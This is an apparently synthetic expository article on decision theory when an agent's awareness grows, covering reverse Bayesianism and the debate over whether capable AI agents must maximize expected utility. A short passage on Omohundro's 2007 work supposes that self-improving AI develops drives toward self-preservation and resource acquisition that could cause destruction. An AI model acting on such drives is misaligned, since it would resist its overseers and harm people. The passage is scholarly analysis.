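# Decision theory under growing awareness and the argument that capable AI agents must maximize expected utility

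## What it means for an agent's awareness to grow

Decision theory studies how an agent with given aims should choose when it does not know what will happen. In the standard version, the agent starts with a complete list of the ways the world might be, assigns a probability to each, and takes the action with the best results on average. Hardly anyone has such a list. An agent's awareness is the set of possibilities it can take into account when deciding, whether or not it thinks them likely. Its awareness grows when it starts to consider possibilities, outcomes or actions that its reasoning had left out.

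Computer scientists and economists have built formal models of awareness since the 1980s. Philosophers took up the general problem later, mostly through a puzzle about new scientific theories. The subject also bears on the coherence argument that capable AI agents will be expected-utility maximizers because other agents are liable to needless losses. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices we can represent as picking the action with the highest probability-weighted utility.

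### Actions, states and outcomes

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book on limited awareness, work with a homely example. A tenant has heard that her rent may go up, and wonders whether to buy an apartment instead. Her main concern is making ends meet. She has two actions, which are things she can do: keep renting, or buy. She considers two states, which are ways the world might be: the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls. Each action in each state results in an outcome. (Economists tend to say "act" for action and "consequence" for outcome.)

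Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. The tenant thinks a rise has probability 0.4. The cells show her utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit.

| | Rent rises (0.4) | Rent same or lower (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep renting | 30 | 90 |
| Buy | 60 | 60 |

The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all the states *s*, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome:

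EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Renting comes to 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 90 = 66 and buying to 60, so she should keep renting. (Where the action itself makes some state more or less likely, the probability of the state given the action, P(*s* | *a*), takes the place of P(*s*). The tenant's decision presumably has no effect on what the landlord charges.)

Many of the arguments for deciding this way show that agents who don't are open to a loss, often through a Dutch book or a money pump. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.6 will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that each return $1 if they win. Exactly one can win, so they lose $0.20. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could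 have kept.

### Learning by ruling states out

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. When the agent learns that some claim B is true, it strikes out every state in which B is false and scales up the rest until they sum to one again:

P_new(A) = P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero

Suppose the tenant has also wondered whether the landlord will renovate. Her 0.4 probability of a rise divides into 0.3 with renovation and 0.1 without, and her 0.6 probability of no rise divides into 0.1 with renovation and 0.5 without. Now she learns that the landlord will renovate. Only the two states with renovation remain possible, and they keep their old ratio of three to one, so the probability of a rise goes up to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Renting is now worth 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45, against 60 for buying, so she should buy.

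The rule only eliminates possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which limits it in two ways. First, it can never raise a probability of zero. "A and B" cannot be more probable than A, so if A has probability zero, the numerator is zero too. Richard Jeffrey's generalization, for evidence that shifts the probability of B without making it certain, has the same limit, because the new probability of A is a weighted average of conditional probabilities that are all zero.

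Conditionalization also cannot add a state. The formula applies only to claims already on the agent's list, and the probabilities on that list already sum to one. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, uses general relativity to show the problem this creates for science. When physicists first encountered the theory, a strict Bayesian (someone who holds probabilities and changes them only by conditionalization) would have had no probability left to assign to it. Its probability would have had to start at zero, and no later evidence could have raised it.

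The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) object in *Reverse Bayesianism* that Bayesian updating can only shrink an agent's universe of possibilities, while in history and in ordinary life that universe also expands. Columbus, for example, could weigh up drowning, turning back, losing ships and reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never conceived of.

This shows that conditionalization is incomplete, not that it is wrong. When an agent learns a fact it had never thought of, *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) treats this as two updates. The agent first becomes aware of the claim, then learns that it is true. Conditionalization handles the second update, but the first needs a new theory.

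### Unawareness and probability zero

Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, because an agent has to have thought of a possibility to give it a probability. In both cases the possibility has no influence on the agent's choice, and Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, notes that many economic models treat unawareness as probability zero. Li's example is an urn of red, black and white balls and a man, Alex, who is unaware of the red ones. Alex is equally unaware of the claims "the ball is red" and "the ball is not red", but they can't both have probability zero, because their probabilities must sum to one.

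In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) uses the symmetry to define unawareness in terms of choices. An agent is unaware of an event if it never cares what a bet pays if the event happens or what it pays if the event doesn't happen. Someone who merely thinks the event is impossible does care about the second payoff. This is hard to test in practice, because offering Alex a bet on red tells him about red.

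The difference is easier to see after his awareness has grown. Suppose Alex is color-blind and at first thinks black and white equally likely. When he hears about red, he should split the half he gave to black between black and red if he has been mistaking red balls for black ones, or split the half he gave to white between white and red if he has been mistaking them for white. His original probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which half he should split. Li grants that a modeler can always mimic such a change with a zero-probability model, by giving Alex a second, separate set of states that he at first thinks impossible. But nothing in that model connects his later beliefs with his earlier ones.

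Unawareness therefore differs in kind from doubt. Schipper's survey of the field, *Unawareness* (2014), compares it with two better-known conditions, risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the agent can conceive of every relevant contingency and assign each a probability. Under ambiguity, it can conceive of them all but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, it cannot conceive of some of them.

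A modeler could still try to keep one big list of states and mark some of them as invisible to the agent. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that the usual models leave no room for this. They discuss a man who is having a house built and has not foreseen that city regulations may rule out the driveway he wants. Three requirements seem reasonable:

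- If he is unaware of something, he does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it.
- He never knows that he is unaware of that particular thing.
- If he is unaware of it, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Now suppose that he is unaware of the regulations. By the second requirement, the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state of the model. In the standard models an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so he knows that this statement is true. But by the third requirement he is unaware of his own unawareness, and by the first it follows that he does not know that the statement is true. This is a contradiction, so an agent in a standard model that meets all three requirements cannot be unaware of anything.

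Dekel and colleagues say the problem arises because these models use the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. A man who has never thought of the regulations should have states in which they are neither in force nor absent.

The word "preclude" was too strong. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof needs the three requirements to hold at every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent considers possible. They impose the requirements only at states that describe situations the analyst wants to model, and construct a three-state standard model in which the agent is unaware of something. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, instead blames the assumption that agents know whatever holds in every state, and revises it. Neither reply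 challenges the diagnosis that the agent's list differs from the analyst's, and a theory of discovery still has to let the agent's list change.

### Refinement and expansion

The tenant's list can change in two ways. Expansion adds a possibility outside all those she had considered. For example, she might realize that the owner could sell the apartment, which would leave her homeless if she had gone on renting. This is incompatible with both of her states, because an apartment that is off the market has no rent to rise or fall. Refinement divides a possibility she had already considered into more specific ones. If she then hears that the central bank might raise interest rates, which would make buying harder to afford, "buy, and the rent rises" divides into a version with higher interest rates and a version without.

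With invented numbers again, her table now looks like this:

| | Rent rises | Rent same or lower | Apartment sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep renting | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Buy, interest rates rise | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Buy, interest rates same or lower | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Suppose that after the expansion she gives a sale probability 0.2 and keeps the two old states in their old ratio of two to three, at 0.32 and 0.48, as the rule called reverse Bayesianism requires. The value of renting falls from 66 to 0.32 × 30 + 0.48 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 52.8. Buying is still worth 60, so she should now buy. If, after the refinement, she thinks interest rates are as likely to rise as not, whatever the landlord does, buying is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50, and she should go back to renting. Her best action has changed twice, although she has learned nothing about where the rent is going. She valued buying at 60 before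 she had considered interest rates, and the expected-utility formula doesn't require the two new values, 30 and 70, to average to 60.

Karni and Vierø reach a similar division by building states out of actions and outcomes. In their framework, a state specifies which outcome each action would have, so two actions and two outcomes give four states. Adding a third outcome, such as syphilis in Europe after the voyages to the New World, expands the set to nine states, five of them outside the original four. Adding a third action instead, such as setting off a nuclear chain reaction, refines the original four states by splitting each in two, which gives eight.

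Refinement and expansion are not always easy to tell apart. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who plans to release a moth that eats prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and who then realizes that the moth might become a pest itself. She has refined her original states if they left open what else the moth would eat, but expanded them if she had tacitly assumed that it would eat nothing else. A modeler can turn every expansion into a refinement by giving the agent a catch-all, a placeholder for possibilities it suspects it has missed, but not every agent suspects that it has missed any.

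For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can fail this test because it lacks the concept, as everyone lacked the concept of an electron before the late nineteenth century. It can also fail because it doesn't think of something familiar, like the tenant, who surely knew that owners sometimes sell. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to a thing from being able to conceive of it, because different logical principles may hold for each. The two failures also call for different remedies. A good checklist would have helped the tenant, but no checklist from 1850 could have mentioned electrons. In both cases, the agent's decision table lacks a row or a column that matters when it chooses.

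At every stage, the tenant maximized expected utility relative to the table she had at the time. The formula did not specify how to get from one table to the next. The question is whether an agent that keeps making such discoveries must still maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses.

An answer has to begin with the exact assumptions of the coherence argument. The next step is to examine the rules for revising probabilities when new possibilities turn up, including the dispute over whether the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. The agent must also value outcomes and actions it has never met before, and sometimes choose while it merely suspects that something is missing. All of this is needed to check whether growing awareness exposes an agent to guaranteed losses, and whether an agent with incomplete preferences can plan sensibly around options it did not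 foresee. Experiments with people and AI systems then show how far actual behavior fits the theory, and the verdict on the coherence argument comes last.

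## Stating the coherence argument and what it assumes

The coherence argument is an attempt to predict how very capable AI systems will choose, without knowing how anyone will build them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs it from some fifteen years of papers and blog posts on AI safety:

1. There are theorems which imply that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
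2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The conclusion concerns only behavior. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) points out that a system could act as if it maximized expected utility without storing a utility function or computing any averages.

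### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The argument started with Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who spoke about self-improving systems at the Singularity Summit in 2007. AI systems at the time used designs ranging from neural networks to theorem-provers, and he asked why the rational agent of economics should be the right model for all of them. He answered, in the text of the talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), that self-improvement tends to remove a system's vulnerabilities to loss or death, so systems of any original design should end up in the same small class of rational agents. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) derived four drives from this process: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He warned that these drives could cause widespread destruction if left unrestrained.

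*Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) summarizes the mathematics, which is in an appendix. The two main steps are that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to be led around the cycle, and that an agent that misprices lotteries will lose money to a bookie. As an invented example of the second step, suppose an agent values item A at 100 and item B at 0, but values a coin flip between them at 60 instead of 50. The bookie sells it the coin flip for 60, flips the coin, and buys back whatever the agent won, for 100 or for 0. Buying back costs 50 on average, so the bookie makes an average of 10 a round. In any single round the bookie has an even chance of losing 40, and it takes many rounds to make a profit nearly certain.

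Smith admired how little Omohundro had assumed. Other derivations of expected utility start from a list of axioms, but Omohundro's required only that the agent avoid exploitation. Thornley later argued that the derivation needs some of the axioms Omohundro left out.

Most people in the field know the argument in the form given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. His 2015 article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, defended the claim about advanced agents. He argued that if an incoherence is simple enough for humans to predict and causes enough loss to matter, then strong optimization by programmers, a training process or the agent itself should remove it. He concluded that we should not expect to foresee any particular incoherence in an advanced agent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) defended the claim about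 theorems. In it, he described a large family of theorems that all point to one mathematical structure, and said that no rival to expected utility has comparable support. He added in a footnote that his own demonstrations were intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and that mathematicians would not call them proofs.

### The pump against cyclic preferences

The simplest of these demonstrations is also the most convincing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay 1 for the item it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash.

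| Trade | Item held afterwards | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
| Pays 1 to swap A for C | C | 99 |
| Pays 1 to swap C for B | B | 98 |
| Pays 1 to swap B for A | A | 97 |

The agent now holds its original item and is 3 poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the cycle can start again. After 33 rounds it has A and 1 in cash. It could have kept A and the whole 100 by refusing every trade, so it has pursued a dominated strategy. No utility function fits its preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

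The argument does not require a swindler. In Yudkowsky's version, which he adapted from Omohundro, the agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It pays $50 for each taxi ride, so it spends $150 to end up where it started. The money can also stand for time or anything else the agent could have used.

The pump depends on the agent judging each trade without considering later ones. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and that the offers stop as soon as it refuses one. If it reaches the last trade holding B, it will pay for A and end up with A and 97. So when it holds C, it is choosing between C with 99 and A with 97. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse the second trade. Knowing this, it pays 1 for the first swap and ends up with C and 99, which it prefers to what it started with. Philosophers have built more elaborate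 pumps to catch agents that look ahead, but those also require the agent to know which offers are coming.

### The four axioms

Avoiding cycles is a long way from maximizing expected utility. The usual bridge is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
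- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when it gets some third thing C otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B. However bad C is, a small enough risk of it is worth taking for the sake of A.

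An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox to show what goes wrong without Independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and let *x* be the utility of $5 million. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9*x*, so *x* is below 1.11. The second requires 0.45*x* > 0.5, so *x* is above 1.11. No value of *x* satisfies both.

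Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you get the certain million with the switch at A, or the 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the flip, you face a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. The coin lands tails. Now you would rather have the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. Leaving it at A would have been better however the coin landed. (Someone who foresaw the second offer could save both pennies, since moving the switch would be pointless.)

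Continuity is harder to defend in this way. Bales finds no argument in the literature that violating it leads to a guaranteed loss. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, however small. That is peculiar, but the agent does get a lower risk for its penny. Bales adds that an AI which cared about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might well behave like this if it thought infinitely many could suffer. This gap in the argument is fairly easy to fix, because there are formal models of choice without Continuity, though they constrain behavior less.

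### What the theorems prove

Thornley's objection goes deeper. He went through the results that people cite as coherence theorems and found none that supports premise 1.

| Result | What it starts from | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | The four axioms, with the probabilities given | The agent maximizes expected utility |
| Savage | Axioms about preferences, with no probabilities given | The agent maximizes expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences |
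| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets at its own probabilities | It is open to a sure loss if it violates the laws of probability or updates by a rule other than conditionalization |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage describe what an agent is like if it satisfies certain axioms. They do not refer to losses, and they do not cover what happens to an agent that violates the axioms.

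Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict only the agent's probabilities. To adapt an example of Yudkowsky's, suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to a renovation, 0.7 to a rent rise if there is a renovation, and 0.2 to both happening. The last number should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. She buys a $1 bet on a renovation for $0.60. She also buys a $1 bet on a rent rise for $0.70, refunded if there is no renovation, and sells a $1 bet on both for $0.20. Without a renovation she loses $0.40, and with one she loses $0.10 whether or not the rent rises. Consistent probabilities would prevent this guaranteed loss, but they would not determine how she compares renting with buying, or give her a preference between every pair of outcomes.

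The complete class theorem, by the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what premise 1 requires, and Yudkowsky thought it was probably the real argument for expected utility. In the previous section's example, renting gave the tenant 30 if the rent rises and 90 if it doesn't, and buying gave her 60 either way. If she could also sign a fixed-rent lease worth 50 either way, buying would dominate it, and no probability of a rise could make the lease her best choice. Renting and buying are both undominated. Renting is best when a rise is less than 50% likely, and buying is best when it is more than 50% likely. So if she avoids dominated actions, she will act like someone who has probabilities and maximizes expected utility.

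But the table already contained a number for every outcome. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument has to prove.

Thornley traces Omohundro's difficulty to the same assumption. The pump above rules out cyclic preferences, but Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. Starting with C, it will pay for B and then for A, but it has no reason to pay to return to C. It might accept a free swap back, but its preferences don't force it to. These preferences violate Transitivity without forming a cycle. Omohundro could treat the absence of cycles as equivalent to Transitivity only by assuming Completeness.

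### Whether capable agents must have complete preferences

An agent that has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences, because there are two ways to lack a preference and completeness allows only indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first if you add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one of the options gets slightly better. No utility function can represent it, because the egg and the album would need equal utilities, and then the egg with a dollar would have to be preferred to the album.

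Writers on AI still disagree about Completeness. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures the preferences of language models, calls preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, because such preferences "lack internal contradiction". Cyclic preferences do involve a contradiction, but a person torn between the egg and the album has not contradicted herself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a model of how an AI should assist a person with several competing utilities has to abandon Completeness. It also objects to how developers collect preference data for training. They make people pick one of two options without letting them answer that the two are incomparable, so the data will look complete even if people's preferences are not.

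In a comment on Thornley's post, Oliver Habryka objected that coherence theorems do exist, since the theorems on the list are real and bear on whether agents are coherent. He argued that by Thornley's standard, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't always hold. He also doubted that most of the writers Thornley quotes meant to claim a proof about every advanced AI, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but that premise 1, as he stated it, is still false.

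Other commenters thought the error was harmless, because no plain-English summary of a theorem lists every assumption, and it is easy to prove that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it shows only that the agent's preferences aren't cyclic.

Habryka's objection to the title has some merit, but Thornley is right about the argument. Premise 1 becomes true, by the complete class theorem, if it begins with "if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive". The argument then needs a further premise, that sufficiently advanced agents will have complete and transitive preferences. A money pump is meant to establish Completeness, but Thornley has proposed a policy that he says protects agents with incomplete preferences from it. Bales suspects that the pump succeeds, at least for predicting how an AI will behave. That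 dispute depends on how an agent plans ahead, so it belongs with the later discussion of planning.

### Pressure toward coherence

Premise 2, that advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, also has problems. An agent may be vulnerable to a loss that it never suffers. Bales notes that an exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and own the right goods. Company boards face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote, although majority preferences can be cyclic. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote, presumably because the danger is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

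Coherence also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world can take more computing power than any system has. And an agent with cyclic preferences may have little reason to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor reverses the last preference, so that it prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A in place of C, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

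Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends a weaker claim. On her account, incoherence does not rule an agent out, but it creates a pressure to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for the pressure to have an effect:

- The agent can detect the incoherence.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to bother.
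- It treats the loss as a reason to become coherent. (It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it liked every trade along the way.)
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Someone with power over the agent, such as its developer, could also correct it. Grace expects such corrections to be modest. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal. It would then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively. The strength of the pressure is unknown, and AI Impacts allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

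This is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2015. He accepted that the argument might not apply to some designs for highly optimized minds, and advised against any approach to safety that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents were not coherent in this way. The weaker claim is much easier to believe than premise 2, but it supports only a tendency toward coherence, and an agent under pressure to become coherent may still be far from coherent.

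### The objection that any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and others have objected that the conclusion is empty even if it is true, because any behavior maximizes expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to the agent's actual history and 0 to every other history. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. It looks like a victim of the money pump, but it may have wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it got everything it wanted for three cents.

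Bales accepts the objection and concludes that the argument needs limits on which utility functions an AI could plausibly have. We might find such limits by studying current training methods, or argue that capable agents will tend to have fairly simple utility functions. Either way, the argument would depend on specific knowledge about AI, which it was originally supposed not to need.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence concerns an agent's preferences as well as its behavior. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second couple has a reason to resolve its conflict and drive off. Similarly, an agent that twitches on the ground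 might want exactly those twitches, or it might have conflicting preferences that it would correct if it could. This seems right for people and couples. For AI systems, the reply requires a way to identify preferences separately from behavior, and Grace grants that it isn't clear what should count as a preference.

In the fruit example, whether the agent wasted money also depends on how outcomes are described. It wasted three cents if "apple" is one outcome, but it may have wasted nothing if "apple at time 1" and "apple at time 3" are different outcomes. Every version of the coherence argument requires someone to fix the list of outcomes before the trading starts.

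### What the argument holds fixed

An agent that keeps making discoveries will revise that list, and other things besides. The argument takes four things as fixed or foreseen:

- The set of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as a sum over a set of outcomes, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries over such a set. A post on the theorem, *VNM expected utility theory*, suggests defining utilities only for a given context of possible outcomes. Before the tenant thought of a sale, homelessness was not in her set and had no utility.
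- Preferences over those outcomes. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every two of them, and the money pump requires the agent's preferences to stay the same from the first trade to the last. The tenant's two discoveries took her from renting to buying and back to renting. If each change of plan had cost her 1, she would have ended up where she began and 2 poorer, although her preferences were never cyclic.
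- The available actions. A strategy is dominated only relative to the alternatives, and the complete class theorem compares policies from a given set. When an agent discovers a new action, a strategy that was undominated yesterday may be dominated today.
- The trades to come. If an agent does not know which offers it will get, Thornley points out, a loss may be due to its ignorance, and need not indicate any defect in its preferences. Someone who knows every offer in advance can work backwards from the last one, but nobody can do that with an offer they have never conceived of.

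## Adding new possibilities and revising probabilities

To give a new possibility any probability, an agent must lower the probabilities of some old ones, because those already sum to one. Karni and Vierø proposed the best-known rule for doing this, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, growing awareness should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If the agent considered rain twice as likely as snow before it thought of hail, it should still do so afterwards.

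They derived the rule from axioms about preferences, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Hayashi had characterized the same kind of change in 2012. That paper applies the rule to an observer who keeps drawing objects of kinds never seen before.

### Building the states

Most decision models start with a given set of states. Karni and Vierø instead define each state as an assignment of an outcome to every action the agent knows about.

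Suppose the tenant can rent or buy, and thinks of only two outcomes, being comfortable and being short of money. Either outcome could follow either action, so there are four states, numbered 1 to 4 in the grid below. When she realizes she could also end up homeless, the grid grows to nine cells.

| | Buying: comfortable | Buying: short of money | Buying: homeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting: comfortable | 1 | 2 | 5 |
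| Renting: short of money | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Renting: homeless | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If she considers only the original two outcomes but thinks of a third action, moving in with her brother, each of the four old states splits in two, depending on whether she would be comfortable there or short of money, which makes eight states. In general, *n* outcomes and *m* actions give *n* to the power *m* states, so ten outcomes and ten actions give ten billion.

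The advantage of this method is that the discovery itself determines the new states. Li's model took as given one set of states for the unaware agent and another for the fully aware agent, so it could not derive the second from what the agent had discovered. The drawback of deriving states this way is that they are rather abstract. For example, "the owner sells the apartment" is not a state in the grid and matters only through its effects on renting and buying.

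Karni and Vierø also let the agent bet on the states, since they infer its probabilities from its preferences among bets. A bet can assign any known outcome, or a lottery over known outcomes, to each state. Adding a bet therefore creates no new states, unlike adding an action, whose result the old states don't specify.

### Outcomes once thought impossible

An agent may be able to conceive of a state and still rule it out. Suppose the tenant is sure that someone who buys can't lose her home. She then gives states 5, 6 and 9 probability zero, which leaves six that she considers possible. (Karni and Vierø define this in terms of choice, so a state has probability zero if the agent never cares what a bet pays in it.) Then she hears that banks repossess apartments. Buying and homelessness were both on her list already, but now she knows that one can lead to the other. The grid still has nine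 cells, but she now has to give states 5, 6 and 9 a positive probability.

Karni and Vierø's example of such a discovery comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but they did not think that the bowls could contribute to the fever.

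This is not growing awareness in the strict sense, and Karni and Vierø don't count it as a genuine expansion of the agent's universe. But it needs a new rule just as growing awareness does, because conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero. The boundary is also less firm than the three-way division suggests. The later *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) describes the mosquito case as the discovery of a new outcome, the germs that mosquitoes carry.

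### The linking axioms

At each stage, Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility. That does not yet connect its preferences before a discovery with its preferences afterwards, which cover a different set of bets. Three further axioms make the connection:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes in the same way before and after the discovery.
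- Awareness consistency, for new outcomes: take any two bets on the old states, and extend both so that they pay the same as each other in every new state. The agent ranks the extended bets as it ranked the originals.
- Projection consistency, for new actions: take two bets that differ in two of the old states, and replace each old state with the group of finer states it has split into, with the same payoffs. The agent's ranking does not change.

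For an outcome once thought impossible, they reuse awareness consistency, with the states that had probability zero in place of the new ones.

Awareness consistency resembles the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two bets should not depend on the states where they pay the same. The axiom is stronger than it looks, because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) proved in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences* that it already implies invariant risk preferences when combined with the expected-utility axioms.

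Suppose the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, where both lotteries are over old outcomes. Then it prefers a bet that gives A in every old state to a bet that gives B in every old state. If both bets are extended so that they give the same results as each other in the new states, awareness consistency requires the agent to still prefer the first bet. Since the bets differ only in which lottery they give in the old states, the agent must still prefer A to B. So anyone who thinks a discovery can change how much an agent values its old outcomes must reject awareness consistency. This matters later for how agents value new outcomes.

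### The ratio rule

Karni and Vierø's first theorem covers new outcomes. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, with the same utilities for the old outcomes, and with probabilities such that, for any two old states *s* and *t* that it thought possible,

P_new(*s*) / P_new(*t*) = P(*s*) / P(*t*)

Suppose a mechanic is looking at a car that won't start. She assigns probability 3/12 to the battery being the cause, 2/12 to the fuel pump, and 7/12 to the starter motor. Then a colleague mentions that this model has an electronic immobilizer, which she had never heard of. She gives it a probability of 1/4. That leaves 3/4 for the old causes, so she multiplies each old probability by 3/4.

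| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 3/12 | 3/16 |
| Fuel pump | 2/12 | 2/16 |
| Starter motor | 7/12 | 7/16 |
| Immobilizer | not on her list | 4/16 |

The old causes are still in the ratio 3 : 2 : 7. If she checks the immobilizer and finds that it works, she conditionalizes on that, and the battery's probability returns to 3/16 divided by 12/16, or 3/12. Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism because the agent's old probabilities are the ones it would return to if it learned that the new possibility was false.

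The same example shows how the proof works. Suppose the mechanic is offered two bets before she hears about the immobilizer. One pays 2 units of utility if the battery is at fault, and the other pays 3 units if the fuel pump is. Each has an expected utility of 6/12, so she is indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything if the immobilizer is at fault, so awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent after she hears about it. Therefore 2 × P_new(battery) = 3 × P_new(fuel pump), so the ratio of the two probabilities is still three to two. The argument works for any pair of old states. The general proof has the same structure. When two bets agree on the new states, the terms for those states cancel, and only one set of relative probabilities fits the agent's ranking of what remains.

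The second theorem covers new actions. The formula is the same, except that each old state is replaced by the group of finer states it was split into. Together these groups cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to one, and each group must keep the probability of its old state. Similarly, if the mechanic learns that a starter motor can fail in two ways, she should divide that failure's probability of 7/12 between them and leave the probabilities for the battery and the fuel pump unchanged.

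Karni and Vierø (2013) point out in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* that a new action can never reverse the agent's preference between two old ones, because the old actions still have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. New outcomes and new links can reverse such preferences, since they may lower the value of one old action more than that of another.

The third theorem applies the ratio formula to states that go from zero to a positive probability. The formula also covers the reverse case, in which the agent learns that an action can't have an outcome it had thought possible. The probabilities of some states then drop to zero, and the rest keep their ratios, which is ordinary conditionalization.

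### The probability of the new possibility

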